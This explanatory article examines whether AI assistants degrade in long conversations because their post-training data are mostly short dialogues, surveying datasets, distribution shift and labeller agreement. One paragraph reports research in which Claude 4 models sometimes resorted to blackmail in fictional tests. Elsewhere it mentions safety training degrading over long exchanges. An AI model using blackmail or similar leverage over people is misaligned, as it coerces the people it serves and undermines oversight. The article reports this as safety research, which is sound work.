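# Short training conversations and how AI assistants behave in long ones

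## How assistants are trained, and the claim about short conversations

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, which is a program that predicts text. A company has trained it further to answer questions, keep a consistent manner and refuse certain requests. Companies do much of this further training on short dialogues, often a single question and its answer. But some people talk to an assistant for hundreds of turns, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. The short-data account is the claim that assistants go wrong in long conversations because this further training used mostly short ones.

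OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" in long ones, but it did not say why. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) point to the training data. They note that published recipes for open models consist mainly of single-turn examples, which they regard as a mismatch with real use. They are concerned with the quality of answers, while the short-data account applies the same reasoning to character and refusals.

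### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, on average) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook The RLHF Book, gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common pattern.

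Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant, usually by some mix of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies, one marked better than the other, either to adjust the model directly or to train a second model that scores replies. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts that OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank replies for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The score may come from such a scoring model or from an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical answer.

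*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open recipe that applies all three in sequence. The stages differ greatly in size. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 6 trillion tokens of pre-training text, about 2.2 million examples in the chat variant's own SFT stage, and about 260,000 preference pairs.

Training produces a default assistant character, which is how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to play another role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the internal activity of three open models. They found one main direction that tracks how assistant-like a model's current role is, and much the same direction in base models. They conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of the characters it can play but "only loosely tethers" it there. The model can still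 play other characters from its pre-training text, such as ghosts, prophets and bards. On the short-data account, these are characters a drifting assistant could move towards.

### What one training example teaches

The model receives a training dialogue as one sequence of tokens. In the RLHF Book's example, a system message (a standing instruction that the user does not see) asks for answers in the style of a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant answers that six is the limit, and the user asks whether it is sure. Software wraps each message in special tokens that mark its role and its beginning and end. It then adds a marker to open the assistant's next reply, and the model continues from there.

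The model learns more from some of this than from the rest. During training, a program compares the model's prediction for each token with the token that actually follows, and the size of the error determines how the model's parameters change. In SFT, developers commonly mask the system and user messages, so the model still receives them as input but its errors in predicting them don't change its parameters. The recipe in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does this by giving every position before the assistant's message a label that the error calculation skips.

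When a training conversation has two or more turns, developers must also choose whether the model learns from every assistant reply or only the last. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a plain chat variant that learns from every reply and a reasoning variant that learns only from the last. To get more training from long dialogues for the reasoning variant, the developers cut each one into as many as five samples that end at successive replies.

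A dialogue of ten turns contains only one reply with nine turns before it, and a dialogue of one turn contains none. Suppose a dataset holds 95 single-turn dialogues and 5 dialogues of four turns, and the model trains on every reply. It learns from 100 replies at turn one, 5 each at turns two, three and four, and none from turn five onward, so its behavior at turn 50 is extrapolated from much shorter conversations. Preference pairs have the same limit, because the two replies in a pair share a history and training compares only the replies.

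### Distribution shift

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for dialogue, in which the conversation so far differs from those in training. Its example is a mathematics tutor trained on the logs of expert lessons. In use, the tutor makes a small mistake in its first reply, and the pupil says they are confused. The conversation is now unlike any in the logs, because the experts never made that mistake. The tutor has not been trained to recover, so further errors become more likely.

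They also derive a limit on the damage. Let $H$ be the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward available in one turn, and $\varepsilon_i$ the distance at turn $i$ between the trained model's choice of replies and that of whoever produced the logs. The two then differ in total expected reward by at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Early deviations carry the largest weights because they alter every later history. If $\varepsilon$ is the same at each turn, the sum is $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, which is $15\varepsilon$ for five turns and $1{,}275\varepsilon$ for fifty. This is an upper bound, and the total in an actual conversation may be far lower, for instance because the user corrects the slip. The derivation also takes $\varepsilon$ as given, whereas the short-data account concerns the size of $\varepsilon$ in late turns. Training on logs that contain no fiftieth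 turn does nothing to keep $\varepsilon$ small at that turn.

A model does not necessarily fail wherever its training had a gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, and attributes this mainly to a gap in coverage. Nearly all the relevant safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests put the model in charge of software tools, and the model seems to have fallen back on what its pre-training text suggests an AI in a dramatic story would do. That gap concerned tools rather than length, so it supports the short-data account only by analogy. However, the researchers then reduced the misbehaviour with 3 million tokens of plain conversation in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios built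 to resemble the tests. Some training evidently affects behaviour well beyond the situations it depicts, so short dialogues might in principle teach good conduct in long ones.

### Why ordinary testing can miss the problem

Let $q(L)$ be the share of real conversations that have length $L$, and $f(L)$ the fraction of conversations of that length in which the assistant fails. The overall failure rate is

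$$F=\sum_{L} q(L)\,f(L).$$

In an invented case with only two conversation lengths, the assistant fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones, and 1% of conversations are long. The overall failure rate is then $F = 0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 5\%$, or about 0.15%. A developer who tested only short conversations would have measured 0.1%, which is too low by about one failure per 2,000 conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about ten long ones and, on average, half a failure among them, even though long conversations account for a third of all failures. Safety tests have often been even less likely than a random sample to detect these failures, because earlier evaluations used short prompts, as *When Refusals Fail* (2025) notes.

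Real conversations are similarly lopsided. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of about 143,000 chatbot conversations, the median length is two turns and the mean is 4.62. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) breaks down a portion of the same collection by product. The median is three exchanges for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but the mean for Gemini is 11.2, which suggests a small number of very long conversations. Counted by conversation, then, short training data match real use rather well, and the mismatch that Graf and colleagues describe is confined to the few long ones. Those still involve many people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) mentions hundreds of millions of interactions. At the invented rates, every hundred million conversations would include a million long ones, with 50,000 failures among them.

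However, $f(L)$ rises with length even if the assistant never gets worse, because a longer conversation offers more chances to fail. Suppose the assistant fails at any given turn with a constant, independent probability of 0.05%. The chance of at least one failure is then about 0.1% over two turns and $1-0.9995^{100}$, or 4.9%, over a hundred. These are almost exactly the invented figures above, without any deterioration. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same constant-rate arithmetic for long tasks, but in their tests, accuracy at each turn falls as the task goes on. Evidence for the short-data account also has to be measured turn by turn, because a count of long conversations that contain a failure would not show whether the assistant got worse.

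### Three things "long" can mean

A conversation can be long in tokens even if it has only one turn, as when someone pastes in a 300-page report and asks a question. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, but performance can suffer well before the window is full, even in a single turn. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance dropped by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information.

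A conversation can also have many turns but relatively few tokens. In the conversations of *ThoughtTrace* (2026), assistant replies average roughly 480 to 810 tokens, so the replies in a twenty-turn conversation would total about 10,000 to 16,000 tokens. Olmo 3's developers prepared its base model for 65,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues deliberately limited their test dialogues to eight user turns and about 4,700 tokens so that weak handling of long inputs would not distort the result.

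Some subjects and situations come up only late in a conversation. A user may spend weeks asking about homework and recipes before mentioning thoughts of suicide. OpenAI's 2026 post describes requests that look ordinary by themselves but mean something different after earlier signs of distress. A developer could train on hundred-turn dialogues about recipes without including any such situations. If assistants do badly in long conversations because of these situations, the problem is that the training data lacks examples of them, not that its conversations are too short.

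### What the account predicts

The short-data account makes four predictions that evidence can test.

1. Training data are short. This is the easiest to check and the least telling, since short data could sit alongside a failure that has some other cause. It is also not uniformly true: of two open SFT collections that *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares, Tulu is 95.5% single-turn and SmolTalk 70% multi-turn.
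2. Behaviour worsens with length when content is held fixed. An experimenter can put the same request after two harmless turns and after fifty, and compare the replies.
3. The worsening begins near the trained length. A model whose training dialogues ran to four turns should falter earlier than an otherwise identical model whose dialogues ran to forty. The onset may be gradual, because examples thin out before they stop. Of the four predictions this one is the most distinctive, as the rival explanations give no reason to expect it.
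4. Adding longer dialogues to the training removes the problem. A fair test needs a comparison model that receives the same amount of extra data in short dialogues; otherwise the improvement might come from more or better data of any length.

Three other explanations compete with this account. A model may imitate its own earlier replies, so that one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues produced this effect by planting wrong answers in a model's history, though models trained to reason before answering did not show it. A model may also use long contexts poorly, so that the opening instruction has less influence as more text follows it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises this hypothesis under the name "attention decay". Or the content of the conversation may be responsible. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their default character in coding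 sessions of up to 15 turns but moved away from it in therapy-like sessions of the same length.

None of these explanations rules out short training conversations as a contributing cause. For example, a model might copy its own mistakes because none of its training conversations included a good reply after a series of bad ones.

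## How long the conversations in training data are

Public post-training datasets consist mostly of short conversations, with averages between one and about five turns. The published figures can be hard to compare because papers count different things as "turns".

### Turns and messages

*Fixing It in Post* compares two open SFT collections, Tulu and SmolTalk. Tulu is meant to teach broad reasoning skills, and over a third of its 911,782 examples are mathematics. SmolTalk, which has 1,024,791 examples, is meant to make very small models converse well. The shares given earlier, 95.5% single-turn for Tulu and 70% multi-turn for SmolTalk, come from counting each message as a turn.

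The largest multi-turn group in SmolTalk, 39.8% of the collection, consists of conversations with six messages, or three turns. The next largest, 28%, has three messages per conversation. A complete turn has two messages, so these conversations must contain something else, most likely a system message followed by one question and one answer. *Fixing It in Post* assigns most of these three-message conversations to a subset called Smol-Magpie-Ultra, which is very unlikely to be right. That subset makes up exactly 39.8% of SmolTalk and, according to the paper's main text, contains three-turn samples, so it matches the six-message group, with no samples left over for the three-message group.

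If the three-message examples are single exchanges, about 42% of SmolTalk is multi-turn rather than 70%, and its average conversation has about 1.9 turns. Tulu's average is about 1.1. In both collections, fewer than 3% of conversations have more than three turns.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, seems to use both units. Its preference data average 3.8 turns per dialogue. These must be full turns, because two categories average only 1.6 and 1.8, and even the shortest dialogue has two messages. The SFT data average 4.7 "turns", but these seem to be single messages. The final reply counts as a turn by itself, and exam-style questions average 2.3, about what a single question and answer would give if each message counted. If so, the SFT average is about 2.4 full turns. Meta's SFT conversations were therefore probably shorter than its preference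 dialogues, even though their reported average is higher.

Other papers use units that fit neither pattern. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), which presents a test of long-term memory, lists chats with 144 user messages and 144 replies as having 107 turns. Counting each user message and its reply as one turn would give 144.

Average conversation length also depends on whether the average is taken over dialogues or over training examples. In Anthropic's early preference data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. A four-turn dialogue therefore yields four comparisons, one at each depth, and the average comparison comes at turn 2.5. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) includes a table of eight preference datasets where the choice makes a difference. The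 overall average in the bottom row is 1.6 turns, close to the result of counting each dialogue once, but the same rows average 2.5 turns if each comparison counts once.

Token counts can also mislead because a single question can produce a very long reply. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) reports that the English examples used to teach the reasoning variant of Olmo 3 average 10,848 tokens. Most of that length is worked reasoning about mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning can also combine a short prompt with a long reply. A speed test of the Olmo 3 training system allowed up to 2,048 tokens for the prompt and up to 32,000 for the reply.

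### The published lengths

The table below gives lengths in full turns, with "about" marking an estimate or a conversion and a dash marking a missing figure. It includes three older or more specialised SFT collections. For one of them, the Phoenix data, *UltraLink* (2024) lists 464,000 dialogues and 893,000 turns. The figures for the other two, Baize and Banking, come from *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), which used them as multi-turn material, so their averages are a poor guide to ordinary collections.

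| Dataset | Stage | Examples | Single-turn share | Mean turns | Mean tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | SFT | 911,782 | 95.5% | about 1.1 | – | *Fixing It in Post* |
| SmolTalk | SFT | 1,024,791 | about 58% | about 1.9 | – | *Fixing It in Post* |
| Olmo 3, chat variant | SFT | 2,152,112 | most | – | – | *Olmo 3*; Graf and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, reasoning variant (English) | SFT | 485,873 | – | – | 10,848 | *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* |
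| Llama 3 | SFT | – | – | about 2.4 | 846 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Phoenix | SFT | 464,000 | – | 1.9 | – | *UltraLink* |
| Baize | SFT | 54,456 | – | 3.95 | – | *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* |
| Banking | SFT | 66,948 | – | 5.01 | – | *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* |
| Olmo 3, chat variant | Preference | 259,922 | – | – | – | *Olmo 3* |
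| Llama 3 | Preference | – | – | 3.8 | 1,042 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Meta's data for Llama 2 | Preference | 1,418,091 | – | 3.9 | 799 | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic Helpful | Preference | 122,387 | – | 3.0 | 252 | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic Harmless | Preference | 43,966 | – | 3.0 | 153 | *Llama 2* |
| StackExchange | Preference | 1,038,480 | all or nearly all | 1.0 | 440 | *Llama 2* |
| OpenAI Summarize | Preference | 176,625 | all or nearly all | 1.0 | 371 | *Llama 2* |

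Two other well-known collections, UltraFeedback and OpenAssistant, are still used in newer training data. Olmo 3 takes 22,303 preference prompts from UltraFeedback and 7,132 SFT prompts from OpenAssistant. We can't tell from these prompt counts how long the conversations are.

The dialogues that Meta paid people to hold were longer than most of the SFT data, but they stayed near four turns for years. Meta collected the Llama 2 preference data in 14 weekly batches and says it sought more multi-turn samples as it went. The first batch averaged 4.4 turns and the last 4.3, with a low of 3.6 in between. Meanwhile, tokens per example nearly doubled, from 547 to 1,008, and much of that increase came from longer replies. The Llama 3 data averaged 3.8 turns. The cost of having people judge long dialogues may be one reason the number of turns didn't grow.

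A developer can also generate longer conversations for training. *Olmo 3* describes 10,000 synthetic multi-turn examples in the chat variant's preference data, just under 4% of the total. For half of them, a language model wrote follow-up requests to an existing prompt. For the other half, the developers placed related questions or paraphrases of the prompt before it as earlier turns, each with its own answer. The second method makes a conversation longer, but none of the added questions responds to the answer before it. A model can learn from such data to answer well after several exchanges, but the data has no examples of a user who presses a point or grows distressed.

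The SFT data for the same model also include multi-turn examples under tool use. The developers had language models write about 200,000 simulated sessions with software tools, and 42.3% of these (about 85,000 sessions, or 4% of the SFT set) have more than one user turn. Graf and colleagues, who tested the effect of adding more multi-turn data, still describe the SFT set as primarily single-turn.

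Long inputs are even rarer in the Llama 3 SFT data, where Meta's "long context" category makes up 0.11% of the examples. These long-context examples average about 38,000 tokens but only 6.7 messages, or a little over three turns, presumably because the user supplied a large document and asked about it. They may help a model use a long context, but they don't show it how to behave late in a conversation.

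### Safety and character

The short-data account depends most on the length of the examples that teach refusals and character, but figures for these are harder to find than overall averages.

In Tulu, three subsets with 111,165 examples, or 12.2% of the collection, deal with safety and with requests a model should decline. *Fixing It in Post* breaks down turn counts by task but not by safety. However, Tulu has only 40,963 multi-turn conversations, so even if all of them concerned safety, 63% of the safety examples would be single-turn. The actual share is surely higher, since much of the multi-turn material consists of information seeking and creative writing.

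Most of Tulu's safety examples consist of one request and one reply, but they are not especially short in tokens. WildGuardMix, one of the three safety subsets, is among the two longest parts of Tulu by that measure. Anyone who looked only at token counts could therefore conclude that the safety training covers long inputs.

Safety examples for Olmo 3's reasoning variant are short. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* reports that the English ones average 739 tokens, which leaves little room for a long exchange, while the mathematics examples average 19,369. These safety examples make up 4% of the examples but, by multiplication, only 0.3% of the tokens. The chat variant's recipe includes 110,295 safety prompts in SFT (5.1%) and 26,671 in preference training (10.3%). The developers list the synthetic multi-turn conversations separately.

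Anthropic's Harmless data are the best-documented exception to single-turn safety training. Crowdworkers tried to get a model to behave harmfully over a conversation, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies. These dialogues average three turns, the same as the Helpful ones, but only 153 tokens. Meta later used them to train the model that scored Llama 2's replies for safety. *Llama 2* gives no separate length for Meta's own safety comparisons because it merges them with the helpfulness data. The SFT figures for Llama 3 cover only what Meta calls its "helpfulness" mix.

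Neither Tulu nor SmolTalk has a category for the assistant's own character. The closest substitutes are advice seeking and role playing, two of the task labels that a language model assigned to each example in *Fixing It in Post*. In Tulu, 7.6% of advice conversations (roughly 2,300) and 17.3% of role-play conversations (roughly 2,500) are multi-turn. SmolTalk has about 58,000 and 33,000 respectively, though some may be single exchanges with a system message. Advice conversations resemble the therapy-like sessions in which Lu and colleagues saw models drift, but almost no conversations in either collection reach the 15 turns of those sessions.

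Conversations in role-playing datasets are somewhat longer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) put the average for existing datasets at around five to ten turns. But these datasets concern characters that a user or developer assigns, such as a vampire or a sitcom boss. They show how well a model stays in an assigned role, which differs from teaching it to remain the default assistant when a conversation draws it away from that role.

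### Training lengths against real use

*ShareChat* reports that its own conversations have a median of two turns, while two larger public logs, WildChat (about a million ChatGPT conversations) and LMSYS-Chat-1M, have a median of one. Training data that matched the typical logged conversation in length would resemble Tulu.

Very long conversations are scarce in these logs. The test dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues have over 100 turns, which makes them longer than 99.99% of WildChat conversations. In a collection of a million conversations, at most about a hundred would be that long. A training set could therefore follow WildChat closely and still contain almost no conversations of the length at which assistants should have trouble if the short-data account is right.

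The picture changes if one counts turns instead of conversations. Suppose that 1% of conversations last 100 turns and the rest last two. Out of every hundred conversations, the 99 short ones contain 198 turns and the long one contains 100, so the long one holds 100/298, or 34%, of all turns. In general, if a fraction $p$ of conversations have $L$ turns and the rest have $\ell$, the long ones hold a share

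$$s=\frac{pL}{pL+(1-p)\ell}$$

of the turns. Training data that stopped at turn four would cover 99% of these conversations in full. They would nevertheless miss 96 of the 298 replies, or 32%, because those come at a depth that no example reaches.

The invented 1% is much higher than WildChat's figure. With $p = 0.01\%$ and the other numbers unchanged, the long conversations would hold only about 0.5% of turns. Conversations that reach a hundred turns are therefore a small share of WildChat even when measured by turns.

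*ShareChat* contains 142,808 conversations and 660,293 turns. The median conversation has two turns, so the shorter half of the conversations can hold at most 142,808 turns, or 22% of the total, and the longer half must hold at least 78%. Moderately long conversations can therefore account for most of the turns people spend with an assistant. A dataset that matches the median conversation can be a poor match for those turns, even without hundred-turn sessions.

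Public logs probably also understate how common very long conversations are. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening is unlikely to do it through a service that publishes its logs. Sites for comparing models attract brief visits. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a platform where people vote between two models' replies, reports around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The WildChat percentage can't show how common hundred-turn conversations are on companion apps or in paid subscriptions.

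### Limits of a length survey

Most of the post-training data behind leading models is private, as *Fixing It in Post* points out. Meta's tables give the closest view of a large company's data, but they date from 2023 and 2024. A company could since have added many long conversations to its training without disclosing it. The short conversations in public datasets make it plausible that commercial assistants also learned from short ones, but they are weak evidence about any particular assistant in use today.

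The short-data account also depends on the longest dialogues, which an average doesn't show. A dataset with a mean of 3.9 turns could include some dialogues of 50. For Llama 2, the length of the training sequences sets a rough limit. Meta used sequences of 4,096 tokens for SFT, and a prompt and reply in its preference data came to about 265 tokens, so about 15 such turns would fill a sequence. Dialogues with much shorter messages could have more turns, but an ordinary 50-turn conversation would not have fitted. Newer models have larger contexts, which remove this limit, so a mean reveals much less about their longest training dialogues.

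Turn counts can also understate the length of training sessions for agents, which are models that work through a task by using tools, often with little input from the user. *Olmo 3* describes about 29,000 training sessions with real search tools, each with a single user turn, however many times the model calls a tool. A coding session with 300 tool calls would also count as one turn. When users take part, the dialogues can be longer than in ordinary chat data. *Close the Loop* (2025) describes a tool-use dataset whose 4,965 multi-turn dialogues average 7.78 turns, with a fifth going past ten and a maximum of 15. Companies that train agents on long tasks may therefore have a great deal of long training material. These lengths alone don't show whether practice at staying on a coding task helps a model keep its character through a long personal conversation.

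It is hard to tell how far short training examples generalise to long conversations. Meta's researchers encountered this problem with Llama 2 when they gave the model a persona or a hobby in the first message and later asked about it, for instance what its favourite hobby was. The ordinary version answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4, and never at turn 6. A version trained with Ghost Attention, a technique that teaches a model to keep following an instruction from the start of a dialogue, still answered correctly every time at turn 20.

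The ordinary version failed at around the average length of Meta's preference dialogues, as the short-data account would predict. But the table's figure of 3.9 turns applies to both versions, and the Ghost Attention version lasted at least five times as long. It also followed an instruction to answer in only one sentence, a kind of instruction its special training had not included. So two models with nearly the same recorded training lengths can behave very differently in long conversations, and only tests of their behaviour can show the difference.

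## Why people find long conversations hard to judge

Preference dialogues much longer than the three or four turns in Anthropic's and Meta's data would have cost far more, because a labeller has to read a conversation before judging a reply to it. Graf and colleagues say multi-turn data is hard to gather at scale partly because collecting conversations by hand is expensive and simulating users is difficult. Long conversations may also be harder to judge well, though there is less evidence for this.

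### The labeller's task

A labeller typically sees the conversation so far and two candidate replies to the latest user message. They read the history for anything the new reply should respect, such as an instruction in the first message or an allergy the user mentioned in passing, then read both replies and pick one.

The instructions also have to specify whether the labeller is judging the last reply or the whole conversation. A warm, admiring reply may be the better of two and still continue a pattern of flattery that began twenty turns earlier, so a labeller might choose it when judging only the last reply but not when judging the whole conversation. But comparing whole conversations means reading two complete histories, and the verdict doesn't show which turn made the difference, a problem that also arises in reinforcement learning. Comparing single replies from separate conversations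 doesn't work either. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) excluded such comparisons from its study of rating methods because a fair one needs two replies to the same history.

The reading adds up quickly. Let each user message have $u$ words and each reply $r$ words. A labeller who comes fresh to turn $k$ reads $k-1$ earlier turns, the new message and two replies. If a fresh reader labels every turn of an $n$-turn dialogue, the total is

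$$W(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[(k-1)(u+r)+u+2r\big]=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}(u+r)+n(u+2r).$$

For long dialogues, the first term dominates and grows roughly with $n^2$. With 50-word messages and 200-word replies, a four-turn dialogue requires reading 3,300 words, which takes about 14 minutes at 240 words a minute. A fifty-turn dialogue requires reading 328,750 words, which takes about 23 hours.

A developer can avoid most of this reading by having one person label all fifty turns in order, which takes only 22,500 words of reading, or about an hour and a half. Anthropic's crowdworkers worked this way, since they were holding the conversations themselves. But all fifty labels then come from one person, who may have grown used to the assistant's manner by the end. A developer could also collect a single label at the last turn. That takes 12,700 words of reading at turn fifty, compared with 1,200 at turn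 four, so the same budget pays for about a tenth as many labels.

### Do raters agree less as conversations grow?

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

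A second turn doesn't seem to make answers harder to judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers to two-turn questions. Excluding ties, these judges agreed with each other 81% of the time on the first turn and 82% on the second.

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested the effect of history more directly. They took replies from 40 dialogues about film recommendations and showed them to raters with none, some or all of the preceding conversation. Agreement between raters (kappa) on whether a reply was relevant rose with more history, from 0.53 to 0.61 to 0.70. Agreement on whether it was useful rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with some history, then fell to 0.56 with all of it. The full history gave raters more to disagree about when it conflicted with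 the user's next message, for instance when a user planned to watch a film they had earlier said they'd seen. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the drop, because the dialogues had only ten or eleven messages of about 14 words each.

Agreement was also low in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), where three raters judged whole dialogues of about ten turns. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was below 0.25 for every label. The paper's explanation is that the questions were subjective and raters could focus on different parts of the dialogue.

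Experts also disagree about which replies are good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were desirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54. If 80% were desirable, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. The figures show that labels are noisy on difficult subjects (psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI). They don't separate long conversations from short ones, so they don't show whether length makes the labels noisier.

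Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied why doctors disagreed across 60,896 judgments of AI replies about health. The length of the reply had no significant effect, but missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement. They didn't test the number of turns. More turns could reduce disagreement by supplying missing context, or increase it by making relevant details harder to find.

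No published study appears to measure how well people agree when judging comparable conversations of different lengths, such as 5, 50 and 200 turns. The closest is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. There were too many messages to label by hand, so a model labelled each one with only the previous three as context. The researchers labelled a sample of 560 themselves and agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.613. People can evidently agree fairly well about single messages from very long conversations, but nobody in this study had to judge a whole conversation.

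### Single replies or whole conversations

What raters are asked to score can matter more than how much they read. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of scoring conversations with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Raters who scored each reply, with the full conversation available, agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Raters who kept a running score of the dialogue so far reached only 0.26. Most of the tasks came from areas where a single turn is normally enough, so the amount of reading is unlikely to explain the low agreement. To keep a running score, raters must decide how much each earlier failure still counts and where one interaction ends and the next begins. In a companion study, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*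 (2019), raters who marked where interactions began reached a kappa of just 0.16.

Scoring every reply takes longer than scoring a conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues had outside raters assess 400 chats of about 15 turns each. Scoring eight qualities once per conversation took a median of 2.8 minutes, while scoring them for every reply took 19.9. Raters generally agreed more on yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether the chatbot contradicted itself, and these took 15.2 minutes. The whole-conversation scores measured overall quality well but distinguished poorly between individual qualities.

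*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that later turns influenced the score for a whole conversation more than earlier ones did. Averaged turn scores matched outside readers' overall ratings reasonably well, but not those of the participants, who may have forgotten what happened earlier.

Scoring replies one at a time can miss gradual changes in an assistant's character, because each reply may look acceptable beside the one before it. For *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset of conversations with text and images, crowdworkers rated single turns, then the full conversation, and only then stated a preference. Asking them for written feedback as well raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but each label took even more work.

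### Fatigue

The evidence on tired raters is mixed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites crowdsourcing research in which performance fell with longer sessions and repetition. It also cites a collection of texts in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá on which agreement between raters declined from batch to batch, though its creators didn't investigate why. But *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found no significant fatigue among long-term crowdworkers, whose accuracy fell by an average of 1.5% over their whole time doing the work. The paper suggests that workers stop or take a break when they feel tired.

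Taking a break is easier between short tasks than halfway through a fifty-turn dialogue, where a labeller must then reread or rely on memory. Siro and colleagues warn of fatigue in very long dialogues, but their own dialogues were too short to test for it. To reduce the reading, they gave raters summaries written by GPT-4. Agreement on relevance was lower with the summaries (a kappa of 0.60) than with the full history (0.70). Raters also complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions, which may be what a labeller most needs when the user is distressed. Agreement was higher, at 0.75, when raters saw an early message in which the user stated their request, but this suits film recommendations, where people rarely change what they want.

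### AI judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on both the first and second turn, slightly more than people agreed with each other. But when it judged pairs of very similar answers twice, with the order swapped, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.

Agreement between an AI judge and human raters can fall sharply when the judge has to work out for itself what matters in the conversation history. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 273 test conversations averaging five turns. An AI judge that read the full conversation agreed with human raters on only 37% of replies. The raters passed fewer than a quarter of the replies, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them over 75% of the time. The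 AI judge must therefore have passed at least half of the replies that the raters failed.

For each test, the benchmark's developers then had people write a yes-or-no question that the judge could answer from the final reply alone. In one conversation, a user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, and the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. With these questions, agreement rose to 94%. A person still has to understand the conversation, but only once, when writing the question. Trained raters needed an average of 154 minutes to produce a test from scratch, or 74 if they edited a machine-written draft. That much time is acceptable for a benchmark, because the same question can be used for every model tested, but training data would need a new question for each new conversation.

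Even these questions needed revision, as *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, 2026) describes. In March 2026, Scale published a new version that rewrote about 54 tasks, a fifth of the set, to tighten the questions and remove cases where several replies could count as correct. Scale also changed the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised agreement with people by more than five percentage points. Adding five points to the earlier 94% would leave almost no disagreement, so the old judge had perhaps become less accurate on the replies of newer models.

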